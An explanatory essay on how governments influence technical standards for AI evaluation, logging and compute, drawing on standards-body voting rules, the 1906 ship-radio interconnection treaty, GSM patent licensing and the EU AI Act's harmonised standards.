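# How governments shape technical standards for AI evaluation, logging and computing power

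## What technical standards are and how governments influence them

A technical standard is a written specification of how to build, measure or do something, for repeated use by many parties. Wi-Fi and the USB-C plug are examples. Engineers and officials are now writing standards for how to test an AI system, what it must record while it runs, and how to count the computing power behind it. Regulators cannot compare two companies' safety tests without such standards, and a law that applies only to "large" models needs a definition of "large". It therefore matters who writes the standards, and whether governments can shape them or prevent one or a few companies from setting them alone.

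The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the World Trade Organization's treaty on product rules, defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved for common and repeated use and that nobody is obliged to follow. If compliance is mandatory, the treaty calls the document a "technical regulation". Unlike the treaty, the definition that the international standards bodies use, which the Croatian standards body HZN publishes, requires a standard to be based on consensus.

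Unlike a law, a standard therefore binds only when a law, a contract or a large customer requires it. Guidelines and ethical principles are voluntary too, but they are vaguer. An engineer can't work out from "AI should be transparent" what to write on a disclosure form. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes the job of AI standards as turning such principles into measures that someone can verify. In legal writing, a "standard" is usually open-ended, like reasonable care, and a "rule" is precise, so technical standards are much closer to legal rules. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and it becomes part of a standard once a body specifies which tasks to use, how to run them and how to report the result. A company's own policy, such as a developer's promise to add safeguards when its models reach some level of ability, covers only that company, which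 can change it at any time.

Some standards, called de facto standards, prevail because most people use them. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. No standards body had adopted CUDA, but for a time it was close to indispensable for training advanced models.

Standards also serve different purposes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sorts them into five types: terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing, and interfaces between products. For governments, the important distinction is between interfaces and the rest. A firm that ignores a popular interface cannot connect its products to anyone else's, so complying is in its own interest. A firm that adopts a demanding test for bias, or a management standard with a lot of paperwork, takes on costs and may see no benefit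 soon. The concern with interface standards is therefore usually who controls them, while for measurement and management standards it is whether firms will adopt them at all.

### What needs standardising in AI

Evaluation is the structured testing of what a model can do, and its results depend on how the test is run. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each problem in a set of hacking tasks on each attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt per problem will report a success rate of about 20%, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report about 89% if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both reports are honest and describe the same model, so a standard has to specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and, more generally, how hard testers must work to bring out its full ability, which specialists call elicitation.

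Logging raises more mundane problems. Suppose one company's AI purchasing agent orders the wrong chemical from another company's automated sales system. The buyer's log shows an order at 14:02 local time, with no order number. The seller's log shows four orders between 12:00 and 12:05, in universal time. An investigator cannot tell which of the four was the mistaken order. A logging standard would specify which events to record, which clock and identifier to use, and how long to keep the record.

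The difficulty in measuring computing power, or compute, is deciding what to include. Analysts count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the main training run and another 0.2 × 10²⁵ on later rounds of refinement, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the model reaches the threshold only if the refinement is included.

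### Who writes standards and who votes

Two private organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write international AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Each country takes part through a national body. Governments designate these bodies but often do not run them. The American one is a private non-profit, while Singapore's is a government department (Kerry, *Small Yards, Big Tents*, 2024).

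Under the ISO/IEC rules (2026), a draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons. The second condition is harder to meet. If only participating members vote, and thirty do so, a result of 20 to 10 meets the first condition but fails the second. Blocking a standard therefore takes more than one country, but a modest coalition is enough.

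Before the vote, the committee's leaders decide whether the members have reached consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Sustained opposition is not a veto, and the rules leave it entirely to the leaders to judge. A country whose people chair committees and run their secretariats therefore has influence beyond its vote. Kerry notes that representatives of EU member states hold most of the secretariat positions in ISO and IEC.

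The European bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 writes the European AI standards, also work through national members with one vote each, but they weight the result. Under CEN-CENELEC (2026) rules, a standard in CEN needs 55% of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all those voting. A standard in CENELEC needs a simple majority plus 71% of the weighted votes. A few large countries can therefore stop a standard that most small ones want. When the European Commission has requested the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* adds a separate count of "Blue-type" members, mainly the national bodies of EU countries. If discussion cannot reconcile the two counts, the Blue-type members decide. National bodies also accept a standstill, which bars them from publishing a conflicting national standard once work on a European one has begun. When the European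 standard is finished, they withdraw any conflicting national standards they already have.

States have their most direct role in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members are governments, with companies admitted as "Sector Members". In one ITU procedure, a draft must receive "consent" at a meeting before it goes to all the states and Sector Members. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* reports complaints that the ITU's loose procedures have let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including some large American companies, have left.

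The IEEE is a professional association of engineers. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* allow either individuals or entities to join working groups, so a company can take part in its own name. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no formal membership. Anyone can join its mailing lists and meetings, and it proceeds by "rough consensus and running code", meaning engineers look for working software before they approve a specification. A government that wants something from the IETF has to send people who can argue for it.

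### Why a worse protocol can prevail

These procedures can matter little if the market has already settled on one company's specification. This happens most easily with protocols, the rules machines use to exchange messages, because a protocol becomes more useful to each user as more people use it, which economists call a network effect.

Suppose six firms use messaging protocol A and three use protocol B, and users of one cannot message users of the other. A tenth firm values A at 1.0 and B at 1.2 on their merits, and adds 0.1 for each other firm it can reach. A is then worth 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 and B is worth 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, so the tenth firm chooses A even though B is the better design.

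The next firm, if it has the same tastes, faces a wider gap, 1.7 from A against 1.5 from B. By then B's existing users also have reason to switch, since each gets 1.4 from B and would get 1.7 from A. If they all switch, the ten firms end up on A with 1.9 each, although each would get 2.1 if all ten moved to B together. No firm has made a mistake, but none can gain by moving to B alone.

If a law requires users of A and B to accept each other's messages, the tenth firm can reach all nine others whichever it picks. A is then worth 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 and B is worth 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, so the firm picks B without any official having to decide that B is better.

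Even an imperfect connection can make B worth more than A. Suppose a contact across the two networks is worth *c* instead of 0.1. Then A is worth 1.6 + 3*c* and B is worth 1.5 + 6*c*, so B is worth more once *c* exceeds about 0.033. The gateway therefore needs to preserve only a little over a third of a contact's value. The example leaves out the cost of building and policing the gateway, and the possibility that a company would not have built a large network had it known it would have to open it.

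Real markets do not always tip towards the worse design. Mueller and Yoo recall that Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth on range and speed, although many people had expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network. But an early lead can still tip a market towards a worse design, which is a reason to watch young protocols with such a lead, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to outside tools.

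### The levers governments have

A government can commission a standard. In the EU, the Commission chooses the subject and purpose and asks CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart, ETSI, to produce the standard. A committee still writes the text. According to Kerry, about a fifth of European standards start as Commission requests, and industry proposes the rest.

A government can also cite a finished standard in law. In 2023 the US Department of Energy incorporated an ISO method for testing pumps into its rules, making a voluntary document part of a federal requirement. The EU uses a softer form. Under its regulation on standardisation (European Union, 2012), whoever follows a cited standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. Courts can give standards a similar effect without a statute, since a company accused of negligence may point to a respected standard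 as evidence that it took reasonable care.

Governments can also promote a standard by buying only products that comply with it. This needs no new regulation of the market, but its effect depends on how much sellers value the government's business, so it is strong for military software and weaker for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of private users. In the United States, a White House circular limits this influence by requiring federal agencies to use standards from voluntary, non-governmental bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. American purchasing therefore tends to reinforce standards that industry has already agreed on.

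Governments can also influence standards at an earlier stage by paying for measurement research. A committee cannot standardise a test that nobody yet knows how to run, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* lists techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings among the topics that still need basic science. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long produced measurement methods and reference materials for standards that others write. If a government funds the first workable method, there is a fair chance that a committee will adopt it.

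Someone then has to present the method at standards meetings. Sending experts can give a government considerable influence because the chair has power over consensus, but governments struggle to match private-sector pay. Mueller and Yoo cite private salaries of up to $800,000 for people with new doctorates in AI. Several governments have set up specialised AI safety institutes, which partly address this problem by keeping technical staff in government.

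Officials can also convene competing companies, which may distrust a meeting hosted by one of their rivals. A public agency can be a more neutral host. A 2012 White House memorandum allowed federal agencies to take this role in areas of national priority. Mueller and Yoo would add the threat of regulation, because they argue that firms cooperate more readily if they believe the government will regulate them when they fail to agree.

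Governments can also influence standards by giving tools away, which is cheaper than most other methods. ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation, cost 199 Swiss francs in July 2025, and buyers still had to work out how to apply it. A public agency can instead release free testing software that anyone can download and run. There is a risk that nobody will download it, but if laboratories adopt its methods out of convenience, the state will have created a de facto standard without issuing a rule.

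The most forceful way for governments to influence a standard is to impose an interconnection duty, which legally requires an operator to exchange messages with users of rival equipment. States imposed one on ship radio early in the twentieth century. Such a duty works for interfaces but not for testing methods. Where it applies, it removes the disadvantage of choosing the smaller network.

### The limit that trade rules set

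When a WTO member government needs a technical regulation, it must use the relevant international standard as a basis if one exists or is nearly complete, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. Legitimate objectives include national security, human health and safety, and the prevention of deception. In all cases, the regulation must not restrict trade more than the objective requires.

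A regulation that serves one of the listed objectives and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If a regulation may significantly affect trade, and it departs from the international standard or no such standard exists, the country must notify the other members, allow time for comments and take the comments into account. A parallel code covers voluntary national standards. A standards body that accepts the code must also base its standards on international ones, and must normally give interested parties at least 60 days to comment on a draft.

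This makes influence in a body like SC 42 more valuable, because the text agreed there becomes the starting point for laws elsewhere. The treaty defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, so a company's private specification does not have the same status.

The agreement has large gaps, however. It excludes governments' purchasing specifications, which fall under a separate treaty on procurement. It also excludes services, and a model that customers rent over the internet looks more like a service than a product. Kerry observes that many countries follow the agreement's approach across standards work generally, but where they do so voluntarily, they can stop more easily than if they were obliged to. The security exception is also broad enough to cover many AI rules.

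### Industry's case and the state's

People who would leave standards to industry argue mainly that it moves faster and has more expertise than government, a case Mueller and Yoo make at length. Rule-making in the United States goes through public comment, impact analysis and interagency review, which can take years, and officials tend to hear about new techniques late. European lawmakers spent more than a year on an AI Act built around single-purpose systems, then had to overhaul the draft when ChatGPT appeared. Governments have also backed bad designs. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let police read encrypted messages, but gave it up after a researcher found serious flaws and few people adopted it. Many governments supported OSI, an elaborate set of network protocols that lost to the simpler ones that run the internet.

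The argument from speed is weaker for formal standards bodies than for industry at large. An ISO/IEC draft spends at least eight weeks in committee consultation, then twelve in a first vote and usually six in a final one, not counting the time needed to write it and respond to comments. Revisions typically happen every five years. Mueller and Yoo concede that the procedures that make a standards body fair also slow it down. Small consortia and single companies set standards fastest, but they have the weakest claim to represent anyone else.

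The case for state involvement begins with that claim. How much bias a test should allow, or how much a developer should disclose, is a choice about other people's interests, and firms that pay for compliance have a reason to choose leniently. Large companies employ full-time standards specialists, while a consumer group may struggle to send one volunteer. Mueller and Yoo themselves describe how civil society groups could make up 15% of a body's participants and mostly oppose a draft, yet the draft could still pass as "consensus". The case also rests on market power, because a dominant firm can steer a standard to raise smaller rivals' costs, or skip the committee and rely on its network, as in the example of the two protocols.

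Defenders of private standards answer that lobbyists capture regulators too, and that chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers limit one another's influence because they want different things. They would also require a committee to reach agreement within each group of participants separately, which would have stopped the draft in the 15% example. Kerry thinks governments have an essential supporting role, but worries that if the United States and the EU go beyond it and press their own preferences on standards bodies because China does, technical merit will count for less.

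The sharpest disagreement is probably over the threat of regulation. Mueller and Yoo rely on this threat to keep voluntary standards from being weak. But it works only if companies believe the state could write a competent rule, and writing one takes scarce expertise that Mueller and Yoo themselves say governments will struggle to hire.

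## How states opened ship radio and mobile telephony to rival firms

Governments have written rules for communications technology that even a dominant firm had to follow. Between 1903 and 1912 they required ship radio operators to accept messages from rival companies' equipment. In the 1980s European governments and their telephone operators agreed on a single digital mobile system, GSM, and reserved frequencies for it.

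### Marconi's closed network

Guglielmo Marconi's company was the first to offer commercial wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code by radio. It leased its equipment to merchant ships and employed the telegraphists who operated it on board. Telefunken (1928), a company history of Marconi's main German rival, records that Marconi set up one subsidiary for British merchant ships in 1900 and another in Brussels in 1901 for most of the rest of Europe.

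Marconi's coast stations refused messages from ships that did not lease its equipment. Howeth (1963) points out in *The Origins of Regulation* that this made a rival's set a poor choice for a shipowner, because it could reach so few stations. The refusals therefore strengthened the network effect. According to a member of parliament in Hansard (1906), the record of British parliamentary debates, two companies wanted to fit a system they thought better but could not, because the only practical receiving stations on the British coast were Marconi's.

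The obstacle was more commercial than technical. Most transmitters of the time used a spark to send bursts of radio waves, and a receiver tuned to the right wavelength could usually pick up a burst from any maker's set. In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from the United States on a liner with German equipment, and a Marconi station refused service to his ship. Howeth places the refusal at Nantucket, where the prince was trying to send his thanks to President Roosevelt. Waterbury (1903), in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy*, places it off the Isle of Wight. Waterbury, an American delegate to the conference that followed, adds that the station first communicated with the ship and stopped only when it found a rival's apparatus on board. If that is right, the two systems were already working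 together before the station refused service.

The company had a reasonable defence. Its supporters in parliament said it had raised £750,000 and spent most of it building an organisation, while its rivals mostly manufactured apparatus. Howeth, a critic of the monopoly, notes that most of the Marconi companies ran deficits for almost a decade. A duty to accept everyone's messages would let a rival sell sets that worked with Marconi's stations without building stations of its own. The company also argued that a single organisation could discipline its operators, and that outside operators would disrupt the service.

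### The Berlin conferences

Germany called a conference in Berlin in August 1903. ITU's *Preliminary Conference on Wireless Telegraphy (Berlin, 1903)* lists nine participating countries, with Austria and Hungary counted separately. All but Britain and Italy supported a draft rule that coast stations must exchange telegrams with any ship, whatever system it used. Italy had a fourteen-year contract with Marconi for all its government departments. Britain's delegates said that their government's telegraph monopoly was not supposed to reach beyond its coastal waters, so Marconi could set its own rules for messages to ships at sea.

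The delegates also argued over whether to compensate Marconi. Waterbury reports that Italy wanted an indemnity for the company, while Britain suggested a surcharge on messages from rival sets. The other delegations rejected both. The Americans thought a company that had built stations in the United States without consulting its laws had no claim to either.

A larger conference in Berlin in October 1906 produced a treaty. The text lists 27 signatories, again counting Austria and Hungary separately, although ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)* gives 30 participating countries. Under Article 3, as translated in the UK Treaty Series' *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909), coast and ship stations are "bound to exchange radiotelegrams reciprocally without regard to the particular system" they use. Governments also had to impose this interconnection duty on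 the private companies they licensed.

Opponents said that different systems could not communicate effectively and would interfere with one another. *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906) reports the American delegation's reply that the US Navy, after three years of experiments, was using eight different systems on its ships and coast stations and was satisfied with the results. Neighbouring stations with different systems had worked without interruption, while some with the same system had interfered with each other. Because the navy had run its own trials, the delegation did not have to rely on any company's word about what was technically possible.

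The duty also needed technical rules, because a station might not hear a ship that was transmitting on a different wavelength. The regulations attached to the treaty fixed two wavelengths for public traffic, 300 and 600 metres. They also set the order in which a station should answer ships that called at the same time, and gave priority to the distress signal SOS.

The Americans wanted ships to accept each other's messages as well. Britain's chief delegate promised to fight this "tooth and nail", then offered to accept it for messages about saving life and property. The Americans refused to compromise and won the vote almost unanimously. Britain then nearly left the conference, because its agreements with Marconi ruled out such a requirement. The delegates therefore moved the ship-to-ship rule into a supplementary agreement, which all 27 countries signed except Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico,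 Persia and Portugal.

### The exceptions and the British bargain

The main treaty had other gaps. A government could exempt coast stations of its choice if it opened others in the same area that served everyone. Eighteen countries declared that they would not use this right, but Britain kept it. Naval and military stations only had to avoid interfering with others and give priority to distress calls. Italy reserved the right not to ratify until its Marconi contracts expired, or until an earlier date if it could negotiate one.

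The rules also made an exception for new inventions. A company could use a system that could not communicate with others if the limitation came from the nature of the system, but not if the company had added devices solely to prevent communication. The drafters did not want to stop a young technology from developing, but they saw that a company might present a deliberate barrier as a technical advance.

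Britain's government had prepared for the treaty well before signing it. An Act of 1904 required wireless operators to hold a licence from the Post Office. Marconi also needed the Post Office's land lines to carry messages from the coast to London, so it had little choice but to bargain. In August 1904 it agreed, under clause 10 of its contract with the Post Office, to accept messages from all systems if Britain joined an international convention. In the debate recorded in Hansard (1907), Richard Haldane, the war secretary, cited this clause to argue that the company could not complain of losing a right it had already signed away.

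The government's delegates had failed to win a surcharge on messages from rival sets, so under the 1904 agreement the government also had to pay Marconi the missing money from public funds for a number of years. This probably made the duty easier for the company to accept, but it also rewarded the company for having shut others out.

Sir Edward Sassoon, who led the opposition in parliament, asked why any station should be exempt if interconnection was harmless. Haldane replied that the Admiralty did not want its instruments hampered by having to receive other people's messages. He was admitting that openness had some drawbacks.

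Stephen Gwynn, an Irish MP, made a better technical objection. With only two permitted wavelengths, if three nearby ships signalled at once, at least two would share a wavelength and jam each other. Gwynn wanted operators to be free to tune away from interference. He also warned that compulsory interconnection would favour inferior instruments, because the most advanced apparatus could not communicate with the rest. Under the treaty, states gave up some capacity to ensure that a ship and a station would be listening on the same wavelength. This was sensible for distress calls but more doubtful for ordinary telegrams. Countries could leave the treaty at a year's notice if the technology outgrew the rules.

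A parliamentary committee recommended joining the treaty, though a substantial minority dissented, and Britain ratified it on 30 June 1908, the day before it took effect. The United States delegates had been the strongest advocates of interconnection, but the Senate did not ratify the treaty until shortly before the next conference in 1912, according to an article from the time reproduced by United States Early Radio History.

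### Whose interest openness served

Governments' own positions in the market explain their votes at least as well as a desire to defend openness against a monopolist does.

Germany had a rival firm to promote. *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (Tworek, 2016) describes how Siemens & Halske and AEG founded Telefunken in 1903, the year of the first conference, with "support and pushing" from the emperor and the government. State contracts supplied 70 to 80 percent of its early revenue. German officials also feared that Britain would add control of radio to its supposed control of undersea cables. During the First World War, they secretly financed Telefunken's attempt to build a worldwide German network, including stations in China that would carry German news. This secret funding shows that the government was not committed to open communications for their own sake.

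The United States was already a customer of Marconi's competitors. By 1903 its navy had tested six systems and ordered 45 more sets of a German one. Marconi's system was not among the six because the company would not compete. The British government also acted out of self-interest. Sydney Buxton, the Postmaster-General, told parliament that ministers were not acting from "altruistic benevolence". He argued that the convention would go ahead without Britain, and that neighbouring countries that were shut out would then build powerful stations across the Channel that interfered with British ones. If Britain joined, ships would normally use the nearest station, and Britain already had the best sites. The convention would also free the Admiralty, the Post Office and Lloyd's from restrictive agreements with Marconi.

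So the countries committed to Marconi resisted interconnection, and the others supported it. Germany could hardly have persuaded 26 other governments to adopt Telefunken's equipment, but it could persuade most of them to stop Marconi from excluding that equipment. A neutral rule was the most a challenger could get. The self-interest behind the rule doesn't make it a bad one, since it also helped every other challenger.

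### What changed in the market

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, less than two months before a radio conference that governments had already planned to hold in London. The Press Association's *Wireless Telegraphy* reported that June that Britain, Italy and Japan now accepted the duty of ships to exchange messages with each other, whatever radio system they used. ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (London, 1912)* describes the result as "an absolute recognition" of free intercommunication. The conference also recommended requiring certain classes of ship to carry radio, with backup power for at least six hours.

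The *Titanic* disaster helped to end the remaining opposition to interconnection, but incompatible equipment had not caused it. The *Californian*, which was near enough that it might have helped, carried a Marconi set, but its only operator had gone to bed. Rules on operators and watch-keeping mattered more for that failure than interconnection did.

There is some evidence that the legal duty itself changed behaviour. The Press Association's report drew on the *Titanic* inquiries, where witnesses indicated that Marconi ships still communicated only with one another four years after the coast-station duty took effect. Britain had declined to be bound by a duty covering communication between ships. The report is one newspaper's summary and cannot show how well coast stations were obeying the 1906 rule, but it suggests that Marconi would not have opened its whole network just because opinion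 had turned against it.

Tworek credits the London conference with enabling Telefunken to prevent a Marconi monopoly. *The beginnings of radio communication in Germany, 1897-1918* gives more credit to the "quenched spark" transmitter, which Telefunken developed for the military between 1905 and 1908. The two explanations are compatible, because a transmitter was of limited use to a shipowner unless it worked well and Marconi's stations would answer it.

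Private deals also helped open ship radio to rival firms. In 1911, before the London conference, Telefunken and Marconi's Brussels company formed a joint business to run radio on German merchant ships. Tworek notes that the two groups also shared patents in the last years before the war. These deals ended a costly fight between the two strongest firms but gave small manufacturers nothing.

The treaty gave no one a right to use Marconi's inventions, and clause 10 of the British agreement expressly protected the company's patents. In the United States, American Marconi sued its largest competitor, United Wireless, for patent infringement and took over its stations and ship contracts in 1912. The rule opening the network to every make of set therefore took effect there when one company was about to control most of the country's sets and stations. A firm that must interconnect cannot use its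 network to exclude rivals, but it may still be able to use its patents to do so.

### GSM

In the early 1980s no firm dominated the European mobile telephony market, but countries had chosen incompatible analogue systems, so a phone bought in one country usually didn't work in another. In 1982 the organisation of Europe's postal and telecommunications administrations set up a working group to design a common system, GSM, which took its name from the group's initials (Groupe Spécial Mobile). Patents became the main dispute in mobile telephony.

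These administrations had unusual power because most were state monopolies that ran the telephone network and bought the equipment, and many also wrote the rules. After trials in Paris, most countries preferred a narrowband system, but France and Germany wanted a wideband one that their own companies had developed. France and Germany gave way in the spring of 1987. As in ship radio, governments had national firms to promote, but this time the two largest backers of a national design accepted another one to gain a larger market.

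Two commitments that year made the agreement credible. In June the European Community adopted a directive requiring member states to reserve frequencies around 900 megahertz for the new system. In September operators from thirteen countries signed a memorandum of understanding committing them to buy equipment and open services in 1991.

To see why manufacturers needed such promises, suppose a GSM phone costs €100 million to develop and each sale earns €50 towards that cost. The manufacturer must sell two million phones to break even. If each country offers 200,000 sales, no single country provides enough to justify the investment, but thirteen together provide 2.6 million. The manufacturer still has to believe that these countries will build networks, and each operator has to believe that phones will be available when its network opens. The memorandum addressed both concerns, and the reserved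 frequencies made it difficult for an operator to return to a national system.

The first commercial GSM networks opened in 1991 and 1992, and the standard then spread far beyond Europe. The American approach is a reason not to credit state coordination with too much. The United States let operators choose among digital systems, which fragmented the market but left room for CDMA, a different way of sharing frequencies promoted by the American firm Qualcomm. Europe gained scale by choosing GSM early, but it relied on others to try CDMA, a form of which its next generation of mobile phones used.

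### Patents and licensing on fair terms

In 1988 the operators asked suppliers to license, free of charge, any patents that others would need to build GSM, so that no manufacturer could use its patents to block the system. Motorola, an American company with many such patents, refused. It preferred to exchange licences with a few large manufacturers that had useful patents of their own, which put companies without patents to trade at a disadvantage. The operators settled for a weaker promise, that suppliers would license their patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

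The European telecommunications standards body ETSI, which took over the work on GSM in 1989, also backed down. In 1993 it adopted a rule that members must license their essential patents unless they named in advance the ones they would withhold. American companies protested, and a trade association complained to the European Commission. In 1994 ETSI replaced the rule with a policy of asking owners of essential patents to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If an owner refuses, ETSI looks for another technology or may stop work on that part of the standard.

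A patent is "essential" if nobody can comply with the standard without using the invention. A standard can make such a patent worth more than the invention itself. Suppose a patented method saves €1 per phone over a free alternative. Before a committee chooses between them, the owner cannot charge more than €1, because manufacturers would use the alternative. Once the method is in the standard and operators have built their networks, switching to the alternative might cost the equivalent of €10 per phone, so the owner could demand up to €11. A promise to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms is supposed to keep the price closer to €1.

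Pocknell and Djavaherian, two lawyers who specialise in these licences, recall that competition agencies warned ETSI more than thirty years ago that standardisation collectively excludes competing technologies. On this view, the promise is one of the conditions for letting competitors choose a single technology together. Patent owners also have a legitimate worry that a manufacturer may use their technology for years while disputing what it owes. If they cannot earn a return, they have less reason to contribute their best inventions.

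FRAND is weak because it sets no price. Two companies can disagree by a factor of ten about what is reasonable, and a court may have to decide years after the phones have gone on sale. CEN and CENELEC, in a position paper on essential patents, describe a continuing debate over whether patent owners use infringement suits to extract excessive royalties from manufacturers that can no longer avoid their technology.

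FRAND promises also don't limit the total royalties on a product. Suppose ten companies own essential patents and each asks for 2% of the price of a €200 phone. A newcomer pays €40 in royalties. If its other costs are €170, it loses €10 on every phone. An established firm with the same other costs exchanges licences to its own patents with most of the others and pays €8 in royalties, so it earns €22. All ten may have kept their promises, since they offered the newcomer the same rate as anyone else who pays in cash.

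GSM came close to this example, because anyone could read its specification but far fewer companies could afford to build from it. Bekkers, Verspagen and Smits note in *Intellectual property rights and standardization* that GSM's designers paid close attention to patents, mainly to stop a single owner from blocking the standard, but that the finished standard still included many essential patents. In the 1990s a handful of companies with strong patent positions, among them Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens, Motorola and Alcatel, supplied most GSM equipment. Their engineering and existing relationships with operators also helped, so patents are only part of the explanation.

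### The conditions for success, and AI

In both cases governments controlled something the companies could not do without. Marconi needed licences, coastal sites and land lines. A mobile operator needed frequencies, and a manufacturer needed orders from operators that were mostly state-owned. This condition is the least certain to hold for AI. A developer does not need a scarce public resource like radio spectrum to offer a model, and it can often serve customers from another country. Governments can set conditions on access to their markets, but a company may then withhold its product, and the government has to be willing to go without it. Data centres and advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to the coast station, although private companies own most of them and only a few states have much control over their supply.

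The duty was also easy to check. A station either accepted a ship's message or refused it, and a GSM phone either worked on a foreign network or did not. A rule about protocols for AI agents could be nearly as easy to check, because an inspector could send a request from a rival's agent and see the response. But a company could answer rivals' agents slowly, offer them fewer functions or reject them on security grounds. The 1906 treaty's ban on devices adopted solely to prevent communication would be hard to apply here, since some of the security reasons would be genuine. Compliance is mostly hard to check for safety evaluations at present, because a poor result may come from how the test was run rather than a breach of a rule.

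Finally, both markets had several capable suppliers. Telefunken could use the opening the treaty gave it, and GSM operators could choose among manufacturers. AI meets this condition better than the others, at least for models, since several companies in the United States and China can build advanced ones. The most advanced chips meet it less well because Nvidia has a strong lead. Even with several model developers, a government that wants an open standard should settle the patent terms before making the standard compulsory, while companies can still choose a different design.

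## The European Union's standards for the AI Act

The European Union can influence AI developers by setting conditions on access to its market. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does this mainly for "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act sets out what these systems must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and later cites in the EU's Official Journal. EU product law has divided the work this way since 1985, for goods such as toys and machinery.

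### From legal requirement to cited standard

The process starts with a broad legal duty. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify what that level is or how to measure it.

The Commission then asks for standards to fill the gap. It sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and replaced it with an updated version in 2025. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), lists the ten areas requested: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system complies).

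National standards bodies send experts to JTC 21, the joint AI committee, to draft the standards. European Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and warn of problems, but they do not draft or vote. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had seven officials registered in JTC 21.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment. JTC 21 normally revises the text in response to the comments, and the national members then hold a formal weighted vote under CEN and CENELEC rules.

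The Commission compares the adopted standard with the Act and with its own request. It uses a checklist to assess whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether other people could reproduce the tests, and whether the standard reinterprets the law. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and authorities must then presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. An annex matches the clauses of the standard to articles of the Act, so a provider can see which requirements this presumption of conformity covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

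So the Commission has a great deal of control over which subjects the standards cover and whether they take legal effect, and much less over their content. It can refuse a bad standard, but companies then have no standard to follow until someone writes a better one.

### What a provider gains

Harmonised standards are voluntary. If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a cited standard on quality management, an inspector who thinks its procedures are inadequate has to prove it. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. A competitor that designs its own procedures may comply with the Act just as well, but it has to show that they meet each requirement, and it risks an authority interpreting the law differently.

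Whether to follow the standards matters more for certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. Article 43 of the Act lets the provider assess its own system if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, to all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must use a "notified body", an outside assessor designated by a national authority. This adds cost and probably months of delay, so a firm would need a strong reason to depart from the standards.

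Most companies will therefore want to use the standards. A ready-made route to compliance would help small companies without legal departments the most, but they would also be hurt the most if larger firms wrote the standard around procedures that only large firms can afford.

### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss its deadline or deliver an inadequate text. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. They are somewhat more binding, because a provider that departs from them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent.

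The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delays and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, but was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It preferred to issue guidance where standards were missing and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

Common specifications are the EU's version of the threat of regulation that Mueller and Yoo rely on. The threat is more credible here than in most places because the Commission has technical staff who know the drafts. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025. But the Commission let JTC 21 fall years behind without adopting common specifications, so committee members have little reason to expect that it will. A decent argument for this restraint is that companies are more likely to understand and accept a text that their own engineers helped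 to write, and officials who wrote one alone might repeat the mistakes that governments made with OSI and the Clipper Chip.

### Why the standards are late

In 2024 the JRC reported that work was slower than expected because participants struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. The Commission's review in February 2025 found that the drafts had requirements at the wrong level of detail and did not fit together well.

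By the end of that year, the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes for a JTC 21 task group. The group writing the dataset standard needed more contributors. The cybersecurity group was rewriting its draft after the Commission found that the draft could not support a presumption of conformity. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

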